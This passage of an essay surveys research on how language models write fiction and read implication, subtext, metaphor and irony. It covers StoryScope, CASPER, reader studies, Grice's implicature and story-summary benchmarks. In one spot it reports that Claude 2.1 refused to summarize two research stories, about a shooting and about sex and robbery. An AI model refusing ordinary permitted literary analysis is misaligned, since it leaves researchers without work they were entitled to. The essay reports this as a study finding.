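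The small models wrote coherently only when continuing the kind of text they were trained on. A model trained on the adult-level stories did badly when given the opening of a child-level story, even though a three-year-old could follow it. The main exception was that models trained on TinyStories could, to some extent, continue stories from the other children's set, and vice versa, because the two sets were made in nearly the same way.

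These models had learned to recombine the patterns of one narrow kind of story. They hadn't simply memorized their training text, because many of the three- to five-token sequences they wrote never appeared in it. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick suspected that the stories' predictability made them easy to learn but also caused this weakness. They didn't try training on a mixture of story kinds, which might have helped. For value learning, their result suggests that a model's fluency with made-to-order stories is weak evidence of how well it would handle other stories.

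### Plot, character and endings

Large models have no such trouble with unfamiliar text, and what they write isn't always easy to read or predict. In conversation, the leading models of 2026 overuse rare word sequences and constructions that take people more effort to process, according to *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026). These constructions include verbs made out of nouns and clauses that leave out "that", as in "the book the teacher recommended". The effect was smaller in essays and varied between models, and the evidence doesn't cover fiction.

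Fiction by large models does look simpler in plot and explicitness. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison in *StoryScope*, using 10,272 published short stories by human authors. A language model read each story and wrote a prompt that could have led to it. Five models current in early 2026 (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5) then wrote stories from the same prompts. Including the originals, the comparison covered 61,608 stories, averaging nearly 5,000 words.

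To compare the stories, the researchers needed specific questions. They had GPT-5.1 summarize 600 of the stories under headings such as plot, time and character, then compare those that shared a prompt and propose questions that would bring out the differences. One question was how explicitly the story states its themes, on a scale from 1 to 5. Another was how far a surprise makes the reader reinterpret earlier scenes. Gemini 3 Flash then answered all 304 questions for every story. People checked 240 of its answers and agreed with them closely.

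The AI stories explained their themes more than the human stories did, and more of them had a narrator who commented on those themes. Their plots tended to be tidy and follow a single line of events, and the protagonist's choices resolved them more often than outside events did. Human authors jumped around in time more and wrote surprises that changed the meaning of what came before. They also made their protagonists' choices more morally ambiguous.

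The researchers trained a program to tell human from AI stories using only the answers about narrative, excluding those about style. It scored 93.2% on a measure that gives human and AI stories equal weight, although AI stories were five times as common. Editing the AI stories for style didn't make them harder to detect. The models had habits of their own, such as GPT-5.4's use of gossip to advance a plot, but their stories were more like one another than like the human ones. Russell and colleagues also ranked all the stories by how unusual their combination of narrative choices was. Human stories averaged the 71st percentile and AI stories the 49th.

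Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER in the Machine*, looked more closely at characters. Their system, CASPER, developed mainly at the University of North Carolina, has a language model judge a story's protagonist on eight measures taken from the literary critic Baruch Hochman. They collected 200 recent stories from a Reddit forum for amateur writers, 50 each of domestic stories, romance, science fiction or fantasy, and thrillers. As in StoryScope, a model turned each story into a writing prompt. Eight models then wrote 4,400 stories. These were GPT-4o-mini and seven models from the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, all older or smaller than the ones in StoryScope.

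| Measure | Question about the protagonist | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stylization | Is this an exaggerated or conventional type, and not a lifelike person? | More often in generated stories |
| Coherence | Do actions, speech and inner life fit together? | Usually, in both |
| Wholeness | Is there enough detail to suggest a complete personality? | Usually, in both |
| Literalness | Is this only an individual who stands for nothing else? | Less often in generated stories |
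| Complexity | Are there several traits or motives, perhaps in conflict? | Usually, in both |
| Transparency | Are thoughts and motives clear to the reader? | Usually, in both |
| Dynamism | Does the character change? | More often in generated stories |
| Closure | Does the ending settle all questions about the character? | In most generated stories but only a minority of human ones |

Human and generated stories differed most clearly in their endings. Most human writers left something about the protagonist unresolved, while the models tended to "play it safe", as Brei and colleagues put it, and resolve everything. Science fiction and fantasy were a partial exception, since only 59% of the generated stories in that category were fully resolved. Protagonists in generated stories also changed more, often from sad to happy.

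Generated characters stand for an abstract idea more often than human-written ones, but this doesn't necessarily give their stories more meaning beneath the surface. A character can represent courage and leave the reader nothing to interpret if the narrator says the story is about courage. StoryScope found that AI stories stated their themes more openly. That fits with Brei and colleagues, who suggested that conventional characters who grow are useful for conveying a lesson.

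CASPER's classifications of individual stories aren't very reliable. Experts who classified 100 test stories by hand agreed with one another only moderately, and the automatic judge did worse. These errors may partly cancel out over thousands of stories, but only if the judge makes them equally often for human and generated ones. The human stories were written by amateurs, some of whom may have used AI, although the researchers screened for this. But StoryScope found much the same tidiness in generated stories when it compared newer models with professional authors. In CASPER, models with 14 billion parameters or more created nearly the same kinds of character as smaller ones.

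Both comparisons show what models do by default. A prompt that summarizes a story in a few lines probably won't mention what the author left unsaid, so a model working from it has no reason to leave the same thing unsaid. The models could write open endings. When Brei and colleagues ran each prompt repeatedly, only 3% of prompts gave the same result for closure every time, so a writer who asked for an ambiguous ending might well get one.

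### What readers prefer

Despite the differences described above, readers did not find generated stories dull in *Bot or not* (2026), a study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University. They took three short stories by human authors, published in a respected literary magazine or a collection, and had ChatGPT write three counterparts on the same themes. In the first experiment, 1,682 adults each read one of the six stories. The researchers told half the readers that a human had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it.

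Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). They also rated any story higher if they believed a human had written it, so the AI stories did best when the researchers passed them off as human work.

In two further experiments, each participant read one human and one AI story and guessed which was which. TVN24's *Nie odróżniali tekstów AI od tych napisanych przez ludzi* reports that 39.93% of 424 people guessed correctly in one experiment and 51.97% of 481 in the other. The second result is about what random guessing would produce. The first is below chance, which suggests that many readers had a definite but mistaken idea of what AI writing is like.

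Smaller studies had similar results. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, gave 20 people two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by Alberto Moravia, a famous twentieth-century Italian novelist, without saying who wrote them. The AI stories did slightly better. The novelist Mark Lawrence (2025) ran an informal test on his blog, in which readers rated very short AI stories above human ones and guessed which were which no better than chance. He warned that the test wasn't rigorous.

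The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes earlier research that was less favourable to AI, in which ChatGPT's stories were consistent and logical but less engaging than human ones. The research found the same prejudice against stories labelled as AI-written.

Readers in Weisberg's study failed to spot AI stories, though a program in StoryScope did so very reliably. The program had learned from more than 50,000 labeled stories, while Weisberg's participants saw only two, both unlabeled. Many human stories also have tidy plots and clear morals, so an untrained reader can't tell much from finding these traits in a single story.

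People can evidently learn to tell AI stories from human ones. Participants who said they knew more about AI guessed better, but those who said they knew more about literature did not. In Farrell's *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?* (2026), 69 translators did no better than chance on average, though 16.2% of them picked out the AI stories.

Readers may have given the AI stories higher ratings because they liked the features that StoryScope and CASPER identified. Weisberg told TVN24 that the AI versions usually stated their main message outright, while the human authors left readers to infer it from what the characters said and did. Subtle writing takes more effort, and she thought people might prefer predictability. Readers can rate a story highly for being clear and absorbing even if it has a neat ending.

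This explanation is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it directly by adding a sentence explaining the message to a human story and checking whether its ratings went up. With only three pairs of stories, the results could also depend heavily on which stories were chosen. The ratings also covered more than ease of reading. La Nación's *Los lectores prefieren las historias creadas por una IA* reports that the questions about quality included whether the style was advanced and whether the characters had depth. Readers on the whole didn't see the AI stories as shallow. CASPER is consistent with this, since it found complex protagonists in most stories of both kinds.

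For value learning, how easily a machine can find a story's values matters more than how popular the story is. Those values are rarely explicit, which was a difficulty for Riedl in 2016, but they are explicit more often in generated stories. This makes generated stories convenient for teaching, but a machine that learned only from them would get less practice at inferring what an author leaves unsaid. It would also see fewer of the morally ambiguous choices that human authors write about, where people most need judgment.

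## Implication and subtext

Human authors leave more unsaid than language models do, so a machine that learns from their stories has to infer what they left out. Some omissions are routine details, such as a diner sitting down before ordering. Others are implications, which the author expects the reader to infer as part of what the story communicates.

### What a remark can imply

The standard account of implication comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). In one of his examples, two people are discussing a friend who works in a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on. The other replies that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark about prison implies something the speaker hasn't said, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person who might steal from the bank. Grice called this kind of unstated meaning an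 "implicature", and researchers who test language models still use the word.

Grice's explanation was that conversation is normally cooperative. People expect one another to contribute whatever the conversation needs at that point, and he sorted these expectations into four groups:

- Quantity: give as much information as the other person needs, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or have no evidence for.
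- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

When a remark seems to break one of these rules, the hearer looks for something the speaker must be thinking that would make the remark cooperative after all. Suppose that a driver is standing beside a car that won't move. The driver says "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by replies "There is a garage round the corner". The driver could reason as follows:

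1. Taken literally, the reply is a fact about a nearby building and doesn't mention petrol.
2. The passer-by has given no sign of being unhelpful, so the reply is presumably relevant.
3. It is relevant only if the passer-by thinks that the garage is open, or may be, and has petrol to sell.
4. The passer-by can expect the driver to see this, and has done nothing to discourage the thought.
5. So the passer-by has implied that the driver can probably get petrol there.

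The driver's reasoning depends on the meanings of the words, the situation, the knowledge that garages sell petrol, and the assumption that the passer-by knows this too. Few people would go through the steps consciously. Grice accepted that a hearer may grasp an implication at once, but he thought it must always be possible to replace the intuition with an argument.

A speaker can also cancel an implication. If the passer-by adds "but it's closed today", the driver no longer expects to get petrol there, though the sentence doesn't contradict itself.

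A writer can imply something by leaving it out. In another of Grice's examples, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil applying for a philosophy job, and says only that the pupil's English is excellent and his attendance has been regular. The teacher must know that the employer wants to hear about philosophy, so the employer concludes that the pupil is no good at it. Fiction writers often rely on omissions like this.

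### From one remark to a whole story

Subtext is also unstated meaning, but it builds up over a passage or a whole story. In one short story, the narrator says of a man called Arkady, "He looked nice", and elsewhere says, "I felt warm in the cheeks". The first remark could be mere politeness, and the warm cheeks could come from a warm room. Together they suggest that the narrator is attracted to Arkady. A reader has to notice the first hint without being sure it is a hint, remember it, and give it more weight when another points the same way.

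Fiction also has two people who might be implying something, the narrator and the author. Grice's passer-by wants the driver to know about the petrol, but a narrator who blushes may not want anyone to know why, or may not know herself. The author put the blush there for the reader. To apply Grice's reasoning, the reader therefore has to start by asking why the author included it. The driver can ask the passer-by "Is it open?", but the reader usually can't ask the author anything.

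*Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) starts from the Italian novelist and theorist Umberto Eco's idea that author and reader cooperate to create a text's meaning. On this view, some subtext has no single correct reading, which makes it harder to test than a remark with a clear implication, such as the one about a garage. Most tests have used remarks of that kind.

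### Tests on short exchanges

Ruis, Khan and colleagues ran an early test in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022), using 600 exchanges that implied yes or no. In one, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and Juan replies "I have to work". For most models, the researchers made two copies of each exchange, one ending "which means no" and the other "which means yes", and checked which copy the model gave a higher probability. Random guessing would score 50%. Models with only pretraining scored 61% at best when given no examples, while people averaged 86.2%.

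Fine-tuning on a wide variety of instructions helped a great deal. GPT-4, added in a later version of the paper, scored 82.3%, rising to 86.5% when the prompt showed it how to reason step by step before answering. Models persistently got wrong the exchange "Is there a bus I can get to the station?" followed by "You can't rely on it". The implied answer is yes, there is a bus. GPT-4 answered no with all six wordings of the prompt, but when it reasoned first, it answered correctly with five of them.

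A model had already matched the average person on this test by the time of GPT-4. Yes-or-no exchanges are a narrow sample of implication, though, and later tests are harder. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026), Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues gave models 271 implications, some from the collection that Ruis's team had drawn on, and asked whether each implied statement was true. On made-up exchanges, the best model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was right 81% of the time and people 91%. On 50 exchanges from recorded telephone conversations, people scored 78% and the best model, the older Llama 3.3 70B, scored 60%. The other leading models in the comparison did worse than guessing.

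The comparison with people isn't quite even. A model was right if it rated the implied statement as more likely true than false. People rated its likelihood on a seven-point scale, and Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues pooled about five people's ratings and counted the result as right if it was above those people's own averages. Experts had also approved every implication in the set, so the correct answer was always "true", and a model that tended to rate statements as unlikely would score badly even if it understood the implications.

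The researchers followed some remarks with another that cancelled the implication, such as "but it's closed today." In the telephone conversations, GPT-5.4 identified the implication and then became less confident of it in only 32% of cases, though its judgment rarely changed when the next remark was irrelevant. Readers of fiction have to make this kind of revision whenever a later page overturns an earlier hint. Two models also correctly judged every implication from "some" to "not all" without seeing the remark that carried it. They already judged "not all" likely to be true, so a right answer on such a test doesn't prove that a model interpreted anything.

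Models can also find implications that aren't there. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) kept a question the same and changed the situation in which someone asked it. In one case, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself", apparently because it gave too much weight to the word "confidently". On 400 difficult items, people were right 88% of the time, OpenAI's o3 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65% and GPT-5 62%. Arai and Ren had picked many of these items because models and people disagreed about them, so the gap on typical items is smaller.

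### Twenty-five unpublished stories

The most careful test of subtext in whole stories is *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which is now old. Nine skilled writers, eight of them with writing degrees, gave the Columbia University researchers 25 short stories that had never appeared online, so no model could have read them or any commentary on them. As a further check, the researchers measured how well a small Llama 2 model predicted the text, with higher scores meaning worse predictions. The model scored 1.3 on the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, which was in its training data, and between 9.2 and 21.6 on the new stories.

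GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B summarized the stories in December 2023 and January 2024. The prompt specified about 400 words, including some analysis. GPT-4 and Claude could process a whole story at once, but Llama 2 had to summarize longer stories in sections and then summarize those summaries. Claude refused to summarize two of the stories, one about a shooting and the other involving sex and robbery.

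Each writer then judged the summaries of their own stories, knowing what those stories were supposed to imply. The job took a writer five to ten minutes, compared with more than an hour for the researchers. Writers scored each summary from 1 to 4 on four questions. The table shows how often a summary got full marks.

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: are the important plot points there? | 56% | 39% | 12% |
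| Faithfulness: is everything correct? | 44% | 30% | 8% |
| Coherence: is it easy to read and follow? | 60% | 59% | 32% |
| Analysis: does it bring out some of the themes? | 56% | 43% | 20% |

The faithfulness figures represent 11 of GPT-4's 25 summaries, 7 of Claude's 23 and 2 of Llama 2's 25. They may be too high, because when seven of the writers went back and marked individual errors, they found an average of nearly one factual error per summary among those that had received full marks for faithfulness.

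Some of the summaries were very good. One writer said that a model "did analysis that even I—the writer—hadn't done!" But Subbiah and colleagues had no summaries by human readers to compare with the models'. Writers know what they meant, and a careful reader might also have missed some of it. The study therefore shows how often these models fell short of the writer's own understanding, but not how they compare with an ordinary reader.

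### Where the summaries went wrong

The writers sorted the errors they marked into categories. These are the ones that matter most for implication:

| Error | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A character's feelings or reactions | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| What a character did | 5 | 6 | 28 |
| Why something happened, or what it led to | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Who a character is or what they are like | 2 | 1 | 15 |
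| Time, place or other details of the setting | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Analysis that the story doesn't support | 18 | 16 | 70 |
| An important point left vague | 15 | 19 | 30 |

Llama 2 made many errors about characters, sometimes merging two people into one or splitting one into two, probably because it read the stories in sections. GPT-4 and Claude read each story whole, and 35 of their 42 factual errors concerned feelings, actions or causes. The other 7 concerned who the characters were or where the story took place, which a story is more likely to state outright.

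A reader who misses a small implication can misunderstand what happens in a story. In one example, a narrator at the summit of a mountain says, "The cold settled into me." A summary reported that the narrator had decided to stay at the summit, but the author meant that the narrator died there.

Grice's reasoning works here too. Taken literally, the sentence means only that the narrator feels cold, which hardly needs saying on a mountain top. If the author had a reason to include it, it must imply something more. Cold that has "settled" isn't going to leave, and people who stay cold on mountains die. A first-person narrator can't easily report their own death, so the author has to convey it indirectly. The summary was a reasonable guess at why someone would still be on the summit, but it presented a death as a choice. Anyone who relied on it to ask whether the narrator acted wisely, or who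 was to blame, would start from the wrong facts.

Narrators whom the reader shouldn't trust caused trouble for all three models. Ten of the stories had one, and their summaries averaged 3.28 out of 4 for GPT-4, against 3.45 for the other stories. For Claude the figures were 2.89 and 3.29, and for Llama 2 they were 2.45 and 2.60. These are modest differences in a small sample, though they all go the same way. One such narrator calls himself practical and claims to want a "small, normal life". He then meets a girl who he thinks is just like him, and adds that she loves traveling. GPT-4 reported that the two shared a desire for a simple life. It had taken his word about himself and then his word that she was like him, and had overlooked the one fact about her in the passage. (A model that believes narrators like this will also believe their opinions about right and wrong.)

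Difficult wording, on the other hand, made no clear difference. Subbiah and colleagues gave each story a grade level with the Flesch–Kincaid formula and found no significant link between the grade and the quality of any model's summaries. One story scored at second grade, the level of a seven-year-old. It begins with "Seaside light" and a feeling of anxiety, and within a few short sentences somebody has shot the narrator's love, or perhaps crush. A second-grader could read every word without understanding what was happening. A story can be easy to read and still leave much unstated, which suggests that training a model on hard words would do little to help it with subtext.

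Story length made no clear difference to the quality of GPT-4's or Claude's summaries either, though no story was longer than about 10,000 tokens. Llama 2's summaries tended to get worse as the stories got longer, but with so few stories this could have been chance. GPT-4's and Claude's summaries scored slightly higher for stories told out of order, with flashbacks, than for stories told in order.

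### Readings more conventional than the story

Some errors replaced what the author had written with something more conventional. Claude misread whom the narrator of the Arkady story was attracted to because it assumed a heterosexual, monogamous situation and overlooked hints to the contrary. Another writer complained that a summary's guesses "presume things about the narrative based on a hypernormative interpretive framework". A third said that a summary lost the hesitation in an ending by describing it as contented when it was supposed to be contemplative.

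A likely explanation is that models learn what usually happens, and these expectations can outweigh faint hints in a story. The program SAM had the same weakness with unusual restaurant meals. A language model also has expectations about love affairs and endings, so it can make this mistake on a much wider range of subjects.

*Social Story Frames* (2025) describes something similar in a model built to interpret stories that people tell in online conversations. When one person told a story about the difficulties of travel, mostly to vent, the model labeled its theme as the importance of professionalism and politeness. In other cases it treated an unresolved situation as if it must have an emotional or moral resolution. These interpretations resemble the tidy endings that models give to stories they write.

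Filling the gaps in a story with convention may be the most troublesome kind of mistake for value learning. Authors often question a convention by hinting that the usual reading doesn't fit. A machine that missed those hints would find the usual values in the story and count it as further support for them. More stories wouldn't correct the mistake if the machine misread them all in the same way.

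### Models as judges of summaries

Letting models mark the summaries would have been much cheaper. Subbiah and colleagues tried this by giving GPT-4 and Claude the stories, the summaries and the same four questions. Claude gave 85% of the summaries full marks for faithfulness, while the writers gave full marks to 27%. Its marks did not correlate significantly with the writers' on any question. GPT-4 did better, particularly on coverage, where the correlation was 0.46. But it gave 64% of its own summaries full marks for faithfulness, while the writers gave full marks to 44% of them.

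This is probably because marking a summary requires the same understanding as writing one. Someone who thinks the climber decided to stay on the summit will see nothing wrong with a summary that says so. A summary can also misrepresent a story without contradicting any sentence in it, and a judge that only looks for contradictions will miss the error. FABLES, an automatic method that has a model check a summary claim by claim, gave all three models' summaries an average of 0.99 out of 1, although the writers had found Llama 2's far less accurate than GPT-4's.

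Newer models may well be better judges, but the study is still a reason to be cautious about any test in which one model judges whether another understood a story, unless people have checked a good sample of the judgments.

### What newer models miss

All three models in the Columbia study are long out of date, but the results are still presented as current. The study won a best paper award in 2025, and in March 2026 Columbia's engineering school published an article about it. *Can AI Understand Literature?* (Young, 2026) describes GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 as "state-of-the-art" and quotes Subbiah, in the present tense, saying that even the best model's analysis of any given story is "essentially a coin flip". The summaries were by then more than two years old. The 44% figure is for GPT-4 as it was in the winter of 2023–24, and it can't be used as an estimate for any model that people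 use now.

Tests from the second half of 2026 suggest that some of the difficulty remains. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 236 open-ended questions written by experts in language and literature. Models that had only been pretrained did poorly, and later training helped considerably, much as Ruis's team had found four years earlier. Even the strongest models still struggled with ambiguity, literary style and questions that rested on a misleading assumption. They did best on logical relations between statements.

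*NARU* (2026) tests AI systems on long Japanese videos. Part of the meaning is in faces and voices, so the results are only indirect evidence about prose. Gemini 3 Flash answered 76.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly overall, but only 57.4% of those about subtext. Random guessing would score 25%.

Neither test repeats what the Columbia team did with unpublished stories and their authors. The nearest thing for early 2026 is informal. A reader of "The Distaff Texts", a short story published online, gave it to three models and asked each to analyse it in depth. The story consists of letters from a slave, and nearly everything important in it is hidden. The reader compared the answers with their own interpretation:

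| What the reader found in the story | ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The narrator, Phoebe and Jessica are poisoning the master | Found | Found | Found, and named the poison |
| The narrator only poses as a humble slave, in case someone intercepts his letters | Mostly missed | Mostly missed | Closest |
| Jessica is a child, and the master is a sexual predator | Mostly found | Found, with evidence | Missed |
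| Julian is really his sister Elizabeth | Missed | Not mentioned | Found |
| Belial stands for writing produced by AI | Missed | Missed | Missed |

This is one story and one answer from each model, so it can't show how often these models miss subtext, and the reader allowed that the interpretation might be wrong. But it illustrates how much they can find. All three worked out a murder plot that the letters conceal. Gemini also identified the poison as lead acetate from a mention of "sugar of lead" and caught the pun in "saturnine", Saturn being the alchemists' name for lead. Two of the models still took the narrator's humility more or less at face value, which is roughly the mistake GPT-4 made with the man who wanted a normal life.

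### Why models miss subtext

One possible cause is missing knowledge. The reader of "The Distaff Texts" wondered whether the models spotted the poisoning because their training data is full of murder plots, and missed Belial because hardly any fiction deals with AI writing. *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind, offers some support. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read stories that stood for historical events, it identified the intended event in 26% of them. Given the most helpful information about the author and the reader, it identified the event in 73%. So it often had the historical knowledge but lacked a reason to apply it. Missing knowledge does not explain the death on the summit well, since any of the Columbia models could have said that people freeze to death on mountains.

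Subbiah and colleagues pointed to theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people know, want and feel. This fits the errors about feelings and the trouble with untrustworthy narrators. *Beneath the Surface* tested this ability more directly with a game based on the board game Dixit. A player secretly chooses a picture, gives a clue to it, and scores only if some, but not all, of the other players guess the picture. To do this well, the player has to imagine how each of the others will interpret the clue.

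Most of the models' clues were too obvious. For a picture of a dragon with several heads, GPT-5 offered "Too many heads of department". Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the fewest giveaways of the Gemini, GPT and Claude models, but everyone still guessed its picture about 60% of the time. Ahuja and colleagues then gave two of the players a set of stories that the others hadn't seen. When the prompt specified who else knew the stories, the stronger models used them well, and their obvious clues fell by 30% to 50%. They showed little sign of working out who knew the stories without that information. The game tests giving hints, not reading them, and the models date from 2025, but the results suggest that they were weaker at inferring what someone else knows than at using that information.

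The models may also have understood more than they put in their summaries. The Columbia prompt called for a chronological summary and some analysis but limited GPT-4 to information from the passage, which could easily discourage a model from reporting a death that the passage never states. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored below 8% on leaving a mystery unresolved in stories they wrote, and suggests that this is because developers train assistants to answer questions and clear up uncertainty. Such training might also lead an assistant to summarize an ambiguous ending as a definite one, even if it had noticed the ambiguity.

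The effect of prompts is further evidence of this. GPT-4 understood the remark about the unreliable bus after reasoning about it, so it could make the inference but hadn't done so unprompted. In Arai and Ren's tests, instructions to consider the situation and the speaker's intention before answering raised the score of GPT-5 Nano, a small model, from 41% to as much as 73%. The instructions made almost no difference to larger models, perhaps because they already did this or had some other difficulty.

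Finally, a model may avoid naming something taboo. Claude 2.1 clearly did when it refused two stories. In a discussion of "The Distaff Texts", someone suggested that the newer models might have noticed everything and chosen to be discreet, and that Gemini might have recognized the abuse if the conversation had continued. But Claude was explicit about the abuse, the most taboo subject in the story, and didn't mention Julian's identity, which is much less taboo. Reluctance is therefore an unlikely explanation for that omission, and it can't explain Belial at all.

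The causes probably differ from one mistake to the next, and a summary alone isn't enough to identify them. A direct question often would be. When a model leaves the death out of its summary, a researcher could ask it what happened to the narrator on the summit. If the model answers that the narrator died, it understood the sentence about the cold and only failed to mention the death. If it answers that the narrator decided to stay, it didn't understand the sentence.

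## Metaphor, irony and allegory

A reader who misses the death on the summit has still understood a true sentence, because the narrator really was cold. But the literal meaning of figurative language is often false or absurd, and the reader has to replace it or find a second meaning behind it.

To understand a metaphor, the reader has to work out a comparison. *LLMs are metaphor machines* uses the example of Shakespeare's Romeo calling Juliet the sun when he sees her on her balcony. The audience has to decide which properties of the sun he has in mind, ignoring that it is made of hydrogen and considering those that suit Juliet, such as its light, its warmth and the way it rises into view.

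To understand irony, the reader reverses the attitude that the words express. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example, in which a father in the car with two children who won't stop fighting remarks how pleasant it is there. He means that he has had enough, and unlike a metaphor, his remark doesn't compare the car to anything.

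An allegory is a story in which the reader can find a second story. In George Orwell's *Animal Farm*, animals drive out a farmer and end up under the rule of pigs. The book never mentions Stalin or the Soviet Union, but its characters and events match those of the Russian Revolution closely enough that a reader who knows the history can follow both stories at once.

For a reader trying to learn values, taking irony literally is more dangerous than missing a metaphor or an allegory, because the literal reading can make perfect sense and express the opposite of what the author values. Readers rarely take a metaphor literally for long, because its literal meaning is usually plainly false, as in "Juliet is the sun." A child who takes *Animal Farm* for a story about pigs misses the parallel with Stalin but may still learn that leaders shouldn't exempt themselves from the rules.

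### Swift's proposal

In 1729 Jonathan Swift anonymously published *A Modest Proposal*, a pamphlet about poverty in Ireland. Its narrator suggests that poor parents sell their one-year-old children as food for the rich. He calculates that nursing a child for a year costs two shillings and a gentleman would pay ten for the carcass, so the mother would make a profit of eight. He thinks landlords have the best claim to the children, since they have already devoured most of the parents.

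Taken literally, Swift's *A Modest Proposal* recommends eating the poor, lists the advantages and answers objections. A program that collected whatever conduct authors recommend would classify it as an argument for cannibalism. It would also conclude that Swift opposed the remedies his narrator refuses to discuss, which include taxing absentee landlords, buying Irish goods and showing tenants some mercy. In fact, Swift found the proposal monstrous and wanted measures like these.

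Reversing the proposal isn't enough either, because readers in 1729 already knew that eating babies is wrong. The reader also has to see that the narrator resembles the people who discussed the Irish poor as if they were entries in an account book. The joke about landlords helps because it treats a familiar metaphor for ruining tenants as a literal statement about what landlords eat.

In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) draw on the literary critic Wayne Booth to break the reading of satirical news into steps. The reader identifies the type of unreliable narrator, what the narrator presents on the surface, and what the "implied author" believes. The implied author is the set of values that the text as a whole conveys. The reader then explains how the gap between narrator and implied author creates the satire.

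The narrator of Swift's *A Modest Proposal* fits the type that Gupta and colleagues call the Naif, who earnestly reports something terrible without seeing that it is terrible. He offers his plan as a practical cure for poverty, but the implied author believes that the rich already treat the poor as livestock. The satire comes from the narrator's calm arithmetic, which shows the attitude Swift is attacking.

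*A Modest Proposal* would be a poor test of whether a language model can recognize irony, because almost everything written about it explains that Swift was being ironic. Researchers need to test models on figures of speech that nobody has explained yet.

### Stock metaphors and new ones

Many metaphors are so familiar that they need no interpretation. People say "computer virus" without thinking of disease, and a model whose training data contains "life is a journey" thousands of times can give its meaning much as it would define a word. New metaphors are a better test of interpretation, but good ones are hard to find. Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak (2023) point out in *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors* that the metaphors psychologists invent for experiments tend to be weak.

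Fig-QA tests whether a reader understands metaphors written by paid crowd workers. For example, the reader is given "The clothing has the smell of a crowded gym" and chooses whether the clothing smells pleasant or awful. Guessing would score 50%. On 1,146 of these metaphors, people were right 94.42% of the time. GPT-3 had scored 68.41%, and GPT-4 scored 91.27% in 2023. Some of GPT-4's errors came from the roughly 3% of questions where it said that neither option fitted.

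Newer models do better still on questions of this kind. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) tested eight models on *PILAPS*, a set of questions in English and Chinese. The short English questions come from the same collection Hu and colleagues used. In one, Bob says of an investment company, "The investors are squirrels collecting nuts". The correct answer, out of five, is that the investors hope for future profit. The wrong answers include that the company has hired squirrels and that Bob is allergic to nuts. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash chose correctly 98% of the time.

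A model from 2026 may have trained on these questions, which have been on the internet for years. The Chinese versions are a partial check because Cao and colleagues made them for this study, changing names, idioms and cultural references that would have sounded odd if translated directly. Gemini scored 90% on the Chinese metaphors, so memorization may have helped a little in English but can't account for most of its success.

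A more basic weakness of multiple choice is that a model can sometimes pick the right answer without understanding the metaphor. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona, 2025) tested models on several collections of metaphors and found that the models' scores depended more on shared wording and sentence length than on whether the text contained a metaphor. A model that has to write its own explanation can't rely on the wording of the answer choices.

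### Explaining a metaphor

For that harder test, Ichien and colleagues used Serbian poetry. A literary expert had picked metaphors out of more than 65 poems of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and put them all in the same form, such as "A cemetery is a sad theatre" and "A waterfall is a wild, unbridled horse". The researchers asked GPT-4 and 39 psychology students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to interpret 55 of these in English translation, calling each one an "expression" so that the word "metaphor" would not hint at how to read it.

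Three student judges, who didn't know that a machine had taken part, scored every interpretation from 0 to 2. GPT-4 scored higher than all 39 students. It wrote that "the final acts of life are commemorated" in the cemetery, alluding to the theatre without mentioning it.

The researchers tried to rule out memory as an explanation. When they gave GPT-4 the original Serbian poems with the metaphors removed, it couldn't fill in the missing lines. They did find the English wording of 19 of the 55 metaphors in online text from before 2022. "Love is radiance", for example, also occurs in an unrelated poem. Both GPT-4 and the students did better on those 19, but GPT-4's lead over the students was no bigger there than on the rest.

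They also reversed each metaphor. "A man is a butterfly" suggests that a man goes through stages of growth, while "A butterfly is a man" hardly suggests anything. Given the reversed version, the students often explained the original without mentioning the switch, as Grice's account of conversation would predict, since hearers look for a sensible meaning the speaker could have intended. The students did this 50% of the time and GPT-4 did it 56% of the time, mostly for the same metaphors.

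Outperforming psychology students who took part for course credit doesn't show that GPT-4 can outperform good readers of poetry. For a stricter judgment, the researchers had it interpret eight whole poems, six of them unpublished. Koon Woon, a poet and editor who had written some of the poems, graded the interpretations without knowing where they came from. He rated seven excellent and one good, but found them formulaic and weak on how a reader feels the poem. He compared them to a well-made meal with no "zesty taste" and began to suspect that the critic was an AI program.

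### Irony in conversation

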